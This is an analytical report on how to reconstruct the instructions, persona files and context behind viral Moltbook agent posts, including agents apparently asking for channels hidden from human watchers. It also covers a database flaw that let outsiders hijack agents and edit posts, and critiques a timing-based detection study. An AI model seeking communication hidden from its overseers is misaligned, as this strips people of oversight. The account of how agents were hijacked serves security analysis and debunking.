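# Recovering the System Prompts, Persona Files and User Instructions Behind Viral AI Agent Outputs

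## What an agent is told before it acts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so it can act without a human message before each step. Every agent has an operator, the person or organisation that sets it up, writes or accepts its standing instructions, and can message or stop it. The model receives those instructions as text, along with nearly everything else that affects a particular output, including notes the agent saved last week and the web page it just opened. When an agent's post goes viral, the public usually sees none of this text. A reconstruction is an evidence-based account of what the agent had received by the time it produced the post.

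An episode from late January 2026 shows why anyone would want to recover an agent's instructions. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, shared screenshots of a post on Moltbook, a new social network for AI agents. The post was a request for private spaces where humans could not follow what agents wrote to each other. Business Today (2026) reprinted one line from it: "Every time we coordinate, we perform for a public audience." Axios' *No humans needed* (2026) quotes Karpathy calling the activity on Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". Some news outlets went further and wrote that the bots were discussing private channels "without human intervention".

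Nothing in a screenshot can support that last phrase. A person may have typed the post or asked an agent for it, or an agent may have produced it after reading a page of similar posts. Dhruv Batra, who worked on a 2017 Facebook experiment that set off a comparable scare, told Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, that nobody outside could tell how much prompting lay behind a specific post. If a model wrote the post, the open question is what text was in its context, meaning all the input it received, at the time.

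### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum that reserves posting for AI agents and invites humans to watch. Matt Schlicht built it with the help of his own bot, and five days after he began, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the site claimed 1.5 million agents and more than 124,000 posts in nearly 15,000 forums called submolts. Meta bought it in March 2026. To join, an operator sends the agent a link to a file on the site, and the agent follows the steps in it to register a name. The site returns an API key (in effect a password for programs) and a link through which the operator claims the account by posting a code on X. Spinner and Illingworth, in *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, built a bot for the site and found that posting this code is the only identity check. It connects the account to somebody on X but does not establish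 that a model writes the posts.

The site developed around OpenClaw, an open-source program by Peter Steinberger that was called Clawdbot and Moltbot during its first two months. OpenClaw runs on the operator's own computer or a rented server and connects a language model of the operator's choice to messaging apps, files, a command line and a scheduler. The model keeps nothing between calls, so OpenClaw must supply the text each time. How it does this determines what an investigator must look for.

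### How OpenClaw assembles the context

A turn starts with a trigger, such as a message from the operator or a timer. OpenClaw then builds a system prompt, the text that comes before any conversation in the model's context. The project's documentation page, *System prompt*, describes its parts. Fixed sections written by OpenClaw's developers cover tool use, the working directory and similar matters, and include a short reminder not to seek power or bypass oversight. The reminder is advisory, and operators can switch it off.

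Into this prompt OpenClaw pastes a set of plain text files from the agent's workspace, a folder that the operator controls. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents misbehave, describe what each file is for:

- AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions: rules of behaviour, priorities, conventions for using memory.
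- SOUL.md is the persona file, a description of the agent's character, tone and limits.
- IDENTITY.md gives the agent's name, a self-description and an emoji.
- USER.md describes the operator, including name, time zone and personal notes.
- HEARTBEAT.md is a checklist for periodic check-ins.
- MEMORY.md is the curated long-term memory: preferences, decisions, lasting facts. It enters private sessions only, never group chats.

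The workspace also has TOOLS.md, for notes on local software. A new workspace includes BOOTSTRAP.md, a script for a first conversation in which the operator names the agent and settles its personality, so a persona file can begin as the record of a short chat. The model does not have to look up any of this. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a site where the research group documents its own agents, explains that the agent never "chooses" to read SOUL.md, because the text is already in place when the turn begins.

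Even with the files, an investigator does not have exactly what the model received. OpenClaw truncates long files, at 20,000 characters each according to one copy of its documentation and at 12,000 according to an earlier copy of OpenClaw's *System prompt*, so a line near the end of a long file may never have reached the model. A hook, which is a small add-on program, can swap SOUL.md for a different persona just before OpenClaw pastes the files into the prompt. How the files reach the model also depends on the version and the model. According to the current documentation, when OpenClaw hands the work to Codex, OpenAI's agent software, HEARTBEAT.md is included only as a pointer to the file, and usually so is MEMORY.md. OpenClaw adds the files on every turn according to the earlier copy, but another OpenClaw page mentions only the first turn of a session.

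Moltbook's own instructions reach the agent differently, through a file called SKILL.md. This is a platform instruction file, which is text that a site supplies to tell visiting agents how to use it and what to post. For each skill the operator has installed, OpenClaw puts only the skill's name, description and file location into the system prompt, and the model opens the file itself when it seems relevant. A reconstruction that covers only the system prompt will therefore miss the contents of SKILL.md. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) reprinted parts of the launch-week version. That version contained commands for reading the feed, posting, commenting and founding submolts, and lines for the agent to add to its own HEARTBEAT.md.

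The conversation so far and whatever triggered the turn come last. If the trigger is a message that the operator sends while the agent is running, it is a user instruction, distinct from the standing files. The model answers with text or a tool call. OpenClaw carries out any call, appends the result to the context and runs the model again. The agent uses tool calls both to publish on Moltbook and to read it, so other agents' posts end up in the same context as the operator's instructions. Kahn notes that a post about robot consciousness enters the context of every bot that reads it and leads to more posts like it. The session log, which is stored on the operator's side and records inputs, outputs and tool calls, would be enough to answer most questions about a viral post.

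| Layer | Who can write to it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's built-in sections | OpenClaw's developers; add-ons from model providers | The public source code |
| AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md | The operator; the agent, unless the operator prevents it | Nothing, unless the operator publishes them |
| HEARTBEAT.md | The same, plus Moltbook indirectly, through the lines it asks agents to add | Nothing, unless the operator publishes it |
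| MEMORY.md and daily notes | Mostly the agent | Nothing, unless the operator publishes them |
| SKILL.md | Moltbook's owners | The version now on the site; the agent's saved copy may be older |
| User instructions | The operator, and anyone else with a channel to the agent | Nothing |
| Posts and web pages | Anyone | The public ones, but not which of them the agent read |

Nearly everything specific to one agent is in the rows that outsiders cannot see, though there are exceptions. The Bau Lab lets visitors browse the files of its agent Flux, and the operator of MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on a software maintainer, later released its SOUL.md. Even when files are public, the date of the copy matters because Shapira and colleagues found that an agent can rewrite any of them, including its own operating instructions.

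### The heartbeat

People who describe an agent as acting "on its own" often mean the heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at intervals to check for things to do, without a new human message. According to OpenClaw's documentation, it fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with certain kinds of Anthropic login. Each time, OpenClaw sends the model a fixed prompt where a user's message would go. The default prompt points the agent to HEARTBEAT.md with the instruction "Follow it strictly", and asks for a set acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. OpenClaw discards that acknowledgement, so most heartbeats leave no visible trace.

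Accounts of Moltbook give a longer interval than the 30 minutes of OpenClaw's timer. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a paper on separating human from machine activity there, describes agents that wake "every four or more hours". Four hours was a condition in the checklist. The launch-week lines that Willison copied have the agent visit Moltbook only if four or more hours have passed since its last visit, and then save a new timestamp. An agent on default settings thus started 48 turns a day and visited Moltbook in five or six of them. If the timer fires on the hour and the half-hour and the agent records a visit at 8:02, only three hours and 58 minutes have passed at noon, so the next visit is at 12:30.

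Moltbook later changed the interval suggested in its skill file. When the security firm Zenity examined the file for *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, the suggested interval was 30 minutes, the same as the timer's. Anyone who draws conclusions from the timing of an agent's activity needs to know which version of the file the agent had installed and how its operator had set the timer.

OpenClaw's heartbeats run by default in the agent's main session, which includes its earlier conversation. A post that appears at four in the morning may therefore follow from a remark the operator typed the previous evening, although the default prompt includes an instruction not to revive old tasks from prior chats. The chat window hides heartbeat prompts, so an operator who scrolls back in good faith may not find them, but the underlying transcript can still contain them. If HEARTBEAT.md exists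 but is empty, OpenClaw skips the run, so on that version of the software, a post from an agent with an empty checklist had some other trigger.

*Autoreflection* (2026), a study of early Moltbook agents, lists many other triggers, including mentions by other users, automatic signals from other software and retries after a failed request. It adds that an agent can check the site and choose not to post. In Shapira and colleagues' laboratory, humans initiated most agent actions. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when their operators had told them to act autonomously. The bugs may partly explain this, though the team saw no unprompted initiative of that kind after a software upgrade either.

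Research papers describe agent runs as "autonomous" even when a prompt written by a human starts them. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) put thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 "autonomous sessions" each. A scheduler opened every session with a line the researchers had written in advance, such as "Check your Moltbook heartbeat and engage per your SOUL.md personality." The agents were therefore responding to a request to go to Moltbook and take part, although nobody was at the keyboard when it was sent.

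### A scale of human involvement

A person may type a post, an agent may write one that nobody asked for, and there are several cases in between. Suppose an agent named Wren publishes one sentence on Moltbook: "I keep a diary my human has never read." The sentence could have come about in any of these ways.

1. A human writes the text. Wren's operator sends the sentence to the site with the account's API key, and no model runs. Or the operator dictates it to Wren, since an OpenClaw agent will publish exact wording on request, as Zenity Labs pointed out.
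2. A human orders the post. The operator messages Wren to confess to a secret diary on Moltbook, and the model finds the words.
3. A human sets the topic. The operator asks Wren to spend the evening in threads about privacy. The diary is the model's contribution.
4. A persona file makes the act likely. Nobody has messaged Wren all day, but SOUL.md has for weeks contained the line "You guard your inner life, even from me." A heartbeat fires, Wren visits Moltbook, and the post follows.
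5. The platform suggests it. Wren has the default persona. SKILL.md explains how to post, and the feed that Wren has just fetched is full of agents confessing to hidden notebooks.
6. Nothing asked for it. The persona is the default, the operator has been silent, and the feed is about phone automation. The diary turns up anyway.

The screenshot is identical in all six cases. In the early weeks, someone other than the operator could also have been responsible. Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz gained enough access to pose as any agent and edit existing posts, and told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post.

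The cases also overlap, and the role of the persona file is the hardest to judge. Wilson and colleagues offer some evidence of how strongly it affects output. They held the model fixed and varied only SOUL.md, and the average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 words for a terse "Oracle" persona to 261 for an "Explainer". A "Contrarian" used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the agent with default files. These differences are large, but each persona had only one agent, and the opening line of every session pointed the agent to its SOUL.md, which may have amplified them. Style is also easier to change than conduct, and the experiment does not show how much a line about secrecy raises the odds of a post about a secret diary.

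Spinner and Illingworth cite agents that competed for upvotes within hours of the launch as evidence of the platform's influence. "Nobody instructed them to do this," they write. "The architecture did." A leaderboard and a feed that can be sorted by popularity are part of an agent's context, like any other text, and if the model was trained on Reddit, its training data included examples of how people respond to such features.

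"Spontaneous" is best reserved for the last case on the list, an act that no standing instruction, user instruction or third-party text called for. A secretive post by Wren fits the general instruction to be secretive in its persona line, even though that line does not mention diaries or Moltbook and the operator may be as surprised as anyone.

### Two claims that sound alike

"No one told it to" means that no one requested the behavior. This is true of Wren even if the persona file or the feed prompted it. "Nothing in its instructions explains it" covers the entire context, so the line in SOUL.md disproves it. An operator can truthfully say the first and be wrong about the second because they forgot what the file contains or never read SKILL.md.

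Much of the excitement over Moltbook came from mistaking the first claim for the second, and some of the debunking made the reverse mistake. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article in which Cobus Greyling, of the agent company Kore.ai, says that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". If direction includes installing an agent and accepting its default files, this is true of every agent but doesn't explain why any particular post was written. If it means that somebody asked for the post, the statement is false whenever a persona file or a feed was enough to produce one, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

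*When Agents Talk* (2026), a security study of the platform, is more careful. It says that human-written files define an agent's behaviour, but that some operators direct their agents precisely while others leave them wide latitude. It still concludes that the human creator determines which topics the agent engages with, which seems too strong. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the default agent took part in eight submolts in a week. All thirteen agents shared one heartbeat checklist, but they visited between one and nine submolts across the persona and model comparisons, so the checklist cannot have dictated the choice.

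Even when a post is spontaneous, the model's training may explain it. Kahn attributes bots' requests for private channels to training data full of science fiction about machines and Reddit users asking to move to direct messages. That would make such a request a likely thing for a bot to write on a forum for bots, even without a plan behind it.

The two claims also need different evidence. An honest operator who remembers every message can support the first. To support the second, an investigator needs the workspace files as they stood at that minute, the saved copy of SKILL.md, the conversation still in the session and the posts the agent had just fetched. A single relevant line in any of these is enough to disprove the second claim.

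## Tracing a viral post to an account and an owner

An investigator can check four things about a Moltbook post without the operator's help: whether the post exists on the site, which account published it, who claimed that account, and what that person stands to gain. Within days of the launch, Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looked into the three most-shared screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He wrote on X, in a summary reprinted by 9to5Mac, that two "were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps" and the other was "a post that doesn't exist".

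Stewart introduced this by saying that a lot of the Moltbook material was fake, and 9to5Mac reported that he had found the posts fake. "Fake" here could mean that a post doesn't exist, in which case there is no agent to investigate, or that it exists but its owner sells something, in which case we still need to find out what the agent had been told.

### Whether the post exists

Anyone can change the text of a web page in a browser before taking a screenshot. To check a screenshot, an investigator searches the site for the post by its address or a distinctive phrase, then saves the text with the post's ID, account and time.

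Failing to find a post doesn't prove that it never existed, because posts can be edited or deleted. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, recounts that a researcher testing Moltbook's database replaced the text of an existing post with a test message and could not restore it once Moltbook had fixed the vulnerability. Moltbook's team deleted the content a few hours later. A screenshot taken before the edit would be genuine, but nobody could now find the original post on the site. Reason (2026) sensibly wrote only that Stewart's missing post "may have never existed".

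Vote counts in a screenshot also need checking, because readers take them as a sign that other agents approve. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a survey of the site after its first weekend, the blogger Scott Alexander describes an agent called Shellraiser that declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, by far the most on the site. He concluded that Shellraiser's operator had found a way to manufacture votes, and that the likely reason was a cryptocurrency named after the agent, with a supposed market value of $4.35 million. *The Moltbook Illusion*, a study by Ning Li of Tsinghua University, counted only 55,932 agents that posted or commented in the first two weeks.

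### From the account to a person

Moltbook profiles display the X handle of whoever claimed the agent. An outsider can therefore trace a post to an account, then to an X handle, and then to anything that person is selling.

Often a post can be traced to the owner's X handle but not to the person behind it. Li classified 18,651 X accounts that owned agents and found that 30.9% had no followers and another 20.5% had between one and nine. A further 6.7% had handles made of five letters and eight digits, a pattern typical of automated sign-ups. An empty account doesn't identify its owner, but it doesn't prove bad faith either, since some people will have opened one just to avoid posting a registration code to their friends.

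One person can also run many accounts. Among 22,020 agents in Li's early data, 6,823 had names that matched those of at least two others after he removed numbers and stock suffixes such as "bot". The largest series, coalition_node, had 167 members. Alexander's survey includes Coalition_node_039 in a faction of agents that tell the others to stop philosophising and ship software. The same operator probably runs all 167 accounts, although the post on its own looks like one agent's opinion.

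The claim of ownership can also be false. During the first weekend, an account named Grok, after the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a tender message about Musk, and Moltbook listed it as verified through the real Grok account on X. The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* identifies the person responsible as Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher. He did not publish his method at the time, but Alexander guessed that asking Grok, which posts what people on X ask it to, to say that it verified the account would have been enough.

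### What a commercial link proves

Stewart wrote in his thread that the agent that proposed a private language for agents was "owned by a guy who is marketing an AI-to-AI messaging app". Platformer also noticed posts about privacy that seemed to promote privacy services. Based on this, Stewart told The Verge that humans seemed to have written, or at least directed, some of the viral posts. He described Moltbook's content to Fortune as a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on a subject that a human had guided.

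A commercial link cannot settle which of these happened, because it shows a motive but not who wrote the text. The owner may not even have requested the post. Eudaemon_0, one of the best-known agents on the site, campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, secure against "humans watching the feed". Alexander found that its own user had made the app it preferred. He read the episode as "less a story about AI rebellion than one about excessive AI loyalty", perhaps with some direct human control as well.

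The loyalty reading fits what is known about how OpenClaw works. An agent whose operator spends the day building a messaging app is likely to have information about that app in its current session, in its saved notes and perhaps in USER.md. A heartbeat then sends it to a forum where other agents are discussing how agents might talk to each other. The app is the most relevant thing in its context, so the model is likely to recommend it, even if the operator is asleep. Alexander takes a similar view of Otto, an agent that supposedly acted on its own when it promoted a product connected with its owner. He thinks that, at best, Otto was an AI that had worked on a project and was now advertising it.

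Eudaemon_0 kept returning to *ikhlas* and *riya*, Islamic terms for sincerity and showing off, which it had picked up from AI-Noon, an agent whose owner uses it for reminders of prayer times. Alexander guesses that Eudaemon_0's app, Claude Connect, kept messages from other agents permanently in the prompt. If he is right, some of Eudaemon_0's most distinctive posts came from a third party's text retained by the owner's software, and neither the owner nor the model had chosen the subject.

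A commercial link is stronger evidence that the owner ordered a post when such links are rare among posts the owner didn't order. By Bayes' rule, an investigator should multiply the prior odds that the owner ordered the post by the probability of finding the link if the owner ordered it, divided by the probability of finding it if the agent picked the topic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of ordered posts about agent messaging have such a link and 45% of unordered ones do. The ratio is two, so an investigator who began at even odds should now put the probability that the owner ordered the post at two in three.

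The second probability could well be high. People who install an experimental agent in its first weeks often build software for agents, and their agents have that software in context. To estimate that probability, someone would have to look up the owners behind ordinary Moltbook posts as well as viral ones.

The link is much stronger evidence against the claim that nothing in the agent's instructions explains the post. The owner's business accounts for the subject whether the owner ordered the advertisement or the agent wrote it without being asked. In either case, the post is no longer evidence that AI agents have begun to want secrecy. Showing that a human wrote it would still require further evidence.

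### The post that Karpathy shared

MIT Technology Review went further than Stewart's conclusion about the post Andrej Karpathy had shared, which asked for spaces where humans could not watch. On February 8, Business Today quoted the magazine's article as calling the post fake and saying "it was written by a human pretending to be a bot".

The magazine has since changed that sentence. In the copy that SoylentNews reprinted in March, the post "was later reported to be fake" and had been "placed by a human to advertise an app". The original wording meant that a person wrote the post. The new wording covers who was responsible for the post and why, and would still be true if that person had told an agent to write it. It also credits the finding to earlier reports. Neither version includes the account's name or the evidence.

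It is hard to establish that the reports concern the same post. Reason describes Stewart's missing post as "the one proposing private communication", which also fits the post Karpathy shared. If they are the same, nobody could have placed it on Moltbook to advertise an app, unless somebody later deleted it. The wording instead suggests Eudaemon_0 as a candidate for the account behind the post Karpathy shared. It refers to "whoever's watching the feed", which is close to Eudaemon_0's phrase about humans watching the feed, and the two have the same theme. This evidence alone is weak, because agents on Moltbook repeat each other's language. Complex reports an unverified claim by a man named Peter Girnus that he wrote the post himself.

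A post ID in any of these reports would have shown which of them describe the same post. Without one, the revised sentence in MIT Technology Review is the best-supported account. Someone probably posted the text to promote an app, but it is not known whether that person or a model wrote it.

### An open database

In Moltbook's first days, outsiders could change the platform's own records. Those records were therefore not better evidence than screenshots and press reports, although a platform's records ought to be.

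Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. A website built on Supabase normally includes a key that any visitor can read. This is safe if the site's developers have switched on row-level security, a set of rules about which records each visitor may see or alter, but Moltbook's developers had not done so. Wiz's researchers found the key in the site's code within minutes and sent a query, which returned agents' names and secret API keys when it should have returned an error or an empty list. The exposed data included 1.5 million of these API keys, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents.

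O'Reilly discovered the flaw independently, and 404 Media reported that it would let anyone take control of the agents and post whatever they wanted. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media verified that the keys were accessible and ran a demonstration with O'Reilly's permission.

Wiz also found that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each, and concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio does show that the advertised population was inflated, since registrations were unlimited and a short script could create any number of accounts. But it is a poor guide to the agents people were reading, because fewer than 4% of the 1.5 million accounts posted or commented in Li's two weeks of data. If his 18,651 owners are the owners of those active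 accounts, they averaged about three each. Neither ratio is evidence of who wrote a given post.

For anyone trying to trace a post, the ability to write to the database was worse than the leak. A stolen API key let an outsider publish new posts under a known agent's name, but write access also let them alter old ones. Wiz demonstrated this with a request that identified a post by its ID and supplied a new title and content, without changing the account name or date. A later reader could have seen words that a stranger had added days afterwards under an established agent's name and the original timestamp. Wiz warned that votes and karma, the site's reputation score, were open to doubt for the same reason. One agent record it printed, for an account called KingMolt, shows a karma of 502,223 and 18 followers.

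A log is good evidence when the people with a reason to change it can't. Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on January 31. Moltbook's first repairs protected the secret keys but left posts open to editing, which it blocked at 00:44 on February 1. Wiz doesn't say when the exposure began. If the faulty settings dated from the launch, posts could be edited for nearly the whole period in which the most famous early ones appeared.

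Wiz reported no tampering by anyone else, and the possibility alone should not count for much against a particular post, because it applies equally to all of them. An owner who wanted to advertise an app already had a valid key and did not need a security flaw. The flaw matters most when a case depends on the site's record alone, for example if an operator denies that the agent published the words. Moltbook's internal server logs might then show whether a later request had changed the post, if the company kept them and agreed to release them.

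After the repairs, people could no longer easily impersonate other people's agents, but owners can still write posts themselves. According to *When Agents Talk*, Moltbook requires agents to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people and programs apart, before they post. A person can solve it by hand or with a language model, then post through the same interface as the agents.

Even a record that nobody could have altered would not contain the prompt. The agent record that Wiz published has a name, an ID, an API key, two codes used in registration, a karma score and a follower count. A post adds a title, some text and a time. Copying all of the roughly 4.75 million exposed records would not have given anyone the operator's files or instructions.

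The private conversations are a partial exception, because text that one agent received from another is part of the recipient's context. Eudaemon_0 said it had learned more about ikhlas in a private conversation with AI-Noon. If that conversation took place on Moltbook, the database would have held a copy, but Wiz says it has deleted everything it accessed.

### "Fundamentally ambiguous"

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how manipulative and hostile content spreads online, examined about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days. According to *The Moltbook Illusion*, the institute concluded that whether a human or an AI wrote a post was "fundamentally ambiguous", and that human influence entered through several channels that the site's design could not close. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* found few reliable ways to tell whether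 an account was an agent, a human or an impersonator.

This conclusion is sound for the text of the posts, because people can imitate bots, bots have learned to write from people, and either can tell the other what to write. Alexander tried to judge by quality. He took some vague and useless replies as a sign of real agents and suspected human help with the unusually coherent ones. But he also acknowledged that a coherent agent might just have better memory software, so coherence becomes a less reliable sign of human help as that software improves.

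Researchers with far more data have made the same kind of guess with greater confidence. *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, lists agents called "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan" among the most prolific manipulators on the site. Riegler, one of the researchers, says that somebody instructed these agents to behave this way. He is probably right, because the names alone suggest a persona that an operator chose. But a public post does not show the instruction itself, and an agent with a provocative name and no further orders might have behaved in much the same way.

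"Fundamentally" is too strong if it means that further evidence could never help. Li objects that the institute treated a difficulty as a conclusion, and he tries to overcome that difficulty by using the timing of posts. Evidence from outside Moltbook can also help with individual cases. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, Alexander confirmed one agent's claim by finding an earlier Reddit post from its owner. In his later survey, he caught another agent making something up. It said that it "used to spend weeks" debating software architecture, but agents of its kind had existed for only a few weeks.

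Checks like these establish whether the content is true. They don't identify the writer, but they can narrow the candidates. When a post contains accurate details of the owner's work, the writer must have had access to them, so it was the owner, the agent or someone they had told. A language model can easily invent a memory, but so can a person pretending to be a bot.

### What survives for rechecking

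Several groups copied parts of Moltbook soon after its early posts appeared. Within four days of the launch, Simula's researchers had set up an observatory to collect posts, and they have since released the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. *Moltbook Risk Assessment*, the observatory's early report, covers three days and nearly half of all posts at that time, although those posts came from less than 1% of the registered agents.

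Li's code and derived data are public too. He collected 226,938 posts, everything the site's public interface returned up to February 10, but complete comment threads for only 11.6% of the 3.86 million comments. The author field is blank in 174,282 of the comments he collected, so an investigator cannot tell which account posted them. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) analysed another collection, of 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from 27,269 agents over nine days.

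These collections overlap, which is useful because each one preserves a post only as it stood when the program fetched it. If somebody edited a post on January 30 and a researcher downloaded it on February 2, the archive would contain the edited text under the original date. With two copies fetched on different days, a researcher can compare the text under the same ID. If it differs, somebody changed it between the two fetches, and if it matches, any change must have come before the first.

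For the posts that made Moltbook famous, the earlier copy would have to predate the repairs of February 1, and few systematic archives are likely to go back that far. But a screenshot posted on X on January 30 has a date set by X, and nobody could alter that date through Moltbook's database. An investigator who doubts Moltbook's record of an early post may have to check it against such screenshots.

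## Detecting human prompting from posting times

Every Moltbook archive records the time of each post, but none includes the prompt behind it. Ning Li, who disputed that authorship on the site was "fundamentally ambiguous", used those times to test for human prompting. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, he reasons that an agent woken by a timer should post at regular intervals, and that a person prompting it will disrupt them. From two weeks of posts, he concluded that humans had driven most of the viral content. That conclusion depends on whether irregular posting indicates human prompting.

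### The coefficient of variation

Li sorts an account's posts by time and calculates the hours between consecutive posts. He discards intervals under one second as duplicate submissions, then divides the standard deviation of the rest by their mean. The result, the coefficient of variation, measures how irregular the intervals are regardless of their length. An agent that waits exactly four hours every time scores 0. Intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also average four hours but score 1.3.

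Li classifies a score below 0.5 as autonomous, a score above 1.0 as human-influenced, and anything in between as ambiguous. He excludes comments, since agents often comment in reaction to something, and requires at least five posts per agent. His data cover 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents, and 9,838 of those agents had enough posts to classify. Of these, 15.3% scored as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous.

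The abstract gives the first two figures as shares of "active agents", but 82% of the agents had too few posts to be scored. Of all 55,932 agents, 2.7% were classified as autonomous and 9.6% as human-influenced. The timing patterns of the unscored agents are unknown, and Li acknowledges that these agents may differ from the ones he could classify.

"Autonomous" in this sense is also much weaker than "spontaneous". Even a perfect timing test would establish only whether a timer or a person started the agent's turn, and a post that a timer started can still result from instructions. An operator who can schedule a task on a computer could fake regular four-hour intervals over dozens of posts with very little effort. Li argues that this would take sustained effort, but concedes among his limitations that operators could schedule their prompts.

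### Irregular scores without a human

A heartbeat wakes an agent but doesn't oblige it to post. Suppose that an agent posts with the same probability p at every heartbeat, whatever it did before. (This calculation and the others below are not Li's, though they use his definition.) The chance that its next post comes at the k-th heartbeat is p(1 − p)^(k−1). The mean wait is then 1/p heartbeats and the standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p, so the coefficient of variation is

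√(1 − p).

The score does not depend on the length of the heartbeat. An agent scores below 0.5 only if 1 − p is less than 0.25, meaning it posts at more than three heartbeats out of four. An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats scores 0.71, and one that posts at a tenth of them scores 0.95. Li's method would call both ambiguous, although no human has prompted either. The 15.3% therefore includes only timer-driven agents that rarely skip a post, and the true share of agents running on timers could be much higher.

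However, random skipping cannot take an agent above 1.0, because √(1 − p) is never more than 1. This gives Li's argument some support, since the 54.8% of agents above 1.0 need another explanation. Human prompting is one possible explanation, and Moltbook's outage of about two days in the middle of the data is another.

A single long gap can make a perfectly regular agent look human-influenced. If an agent posts at sixty four-hour intervals and has one gap of 44 hours, which is Li's figure for the length of the shutdown, the mean interval is 4.66 hours and the standard deviation is 5.08 hours. The coefficient of variation is then about 1.09, which falls in the human-influenced category. Without the gap it would be 0, the bottom of the scale.

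With a 44-hour gap, any number of four-hour intervals from 2 to 76, not just sixty, gives a score above 1.0, and a fourteen-day window has room for at most 73 besides the gap. So if the gap stayed in the data, every agent that posted strictly every four hours before and after the shutdown would count as human-influenced.

The gap seems to have stayed in the data. Li describes removing only intervals under one second, and the methods section of the first version mentions no filter. His code is public, so anyone could check it for steps the methods section omits and recalculate the scores without the gap.

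The gap cannot account for all of the 54.8%, because it affects only agents that posted both before and after the shutdown. Li counts 37,130 agents that first posted after the first ten days of data. But these agents could have gaps too, since many people run OpenClaw on computers they switch off at night. An agent that posts every half hour for sixteen hours and is then offline for eight scores 1.77.

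Moltbook's switch from four-hour to 30-minute checks also happened during the period Li studied. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) dates the switch to February 5, based on archived copies of the instruction files, and Li's data run to February 10. An agent that followed its instructions exactly and posted at every check, for five days under each setting, would have 30 intervals of four hours and 240 of half an hour. The coefficient of variation of those intervals would be 1.24.

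### From version 1 to version 2

Li submitted *The Moltbook Illusion* on February 7, eleven days after the first posts in his data. The second version, dated February 12, reports considerably different results.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Agents | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Minimum posts for a score | 3 | 5 |
| Agents with a score | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous (below 0.5) | 26.5% | 15.3% |
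| Ambiguous (0.5 to 1.0) | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced (above 1.0) | 36.8% | 54.8% |
| Viral themes judged likely human-seeded | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Li attributes the higher human-influenced share to the longer window and to leaving out comments. The longer window can't explain much of the 11.2-percentage-point fall in the autonomous share, because he estimates that it lowered the share by 4.7 points while newly arrived agents raised it by 4.6. The methods section of version 1 already describes intervals between posts, which suggests that comments were left out then too.

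He doesn't mention the higher minimum as a reason, but it probably contributed. An account with three posts has only two intervals, and the coefficient of variation of two intervals cannot exceed 1.0 (or 1.41, if the standard deviation is calculated with the usual correction for small samples). Even two random intervals would score below 0.5 about half the time, or a third of the time with the correction. Version 1 therefore made accounts with very few posts look more autonomous than they were. Five posts give four intervals, which is better but still very few for judging how regularly an account posts.

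The justification for the method also changed. Version 1 relied on agreement between timing and other signs of human involvement. The share of agents whose owners had no followers on X rose from 18.3% among the most regular posters to 28.5% among the most irregular, and a score for promotional and otherwise suspicious content rose from 0.057 to 0.118. Li wrote that if the timing captured only random variation, it should have no systematic relationship with content or owner profiles.

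In version 2, Li found no such relationship between timing and either content (P = 0.20) or owners (P = 0.42). He now calls the lack of association "informative" and concludes that the signals measure different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, since an operator can schedule advertisements or prompt philosophical posts at odd hours. But by the reasoning of version 1, the lack of association is evidence against the method.

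The content measure in version 2 may have been too crude to detect a link. Li says he matched keywords because scoring by a language model was unavailable for the larger dataset, but he writes in his methods section that a language model scored all 226,938 posts. He warns in a note that he worked under extreme time pressure, relied extensively on AI tools and may have left errors. A problem with the content scores would not explain why the link with owners disappeared too.

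Li also lists as a limitation that he had no set of posts known to be prompted or unprompted. Without one, and without support from content or owners, he bases his argument mainly on the shutdown.

### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Moltbook went offline after its database was exposed, and it reset the agents' login credentials when it came back. This served as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some groups differently from others and so lets researchers compare them without running their own experiment. Li found that 87.7% of authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of authors overall, and concluded that human-operated agents had returned first.

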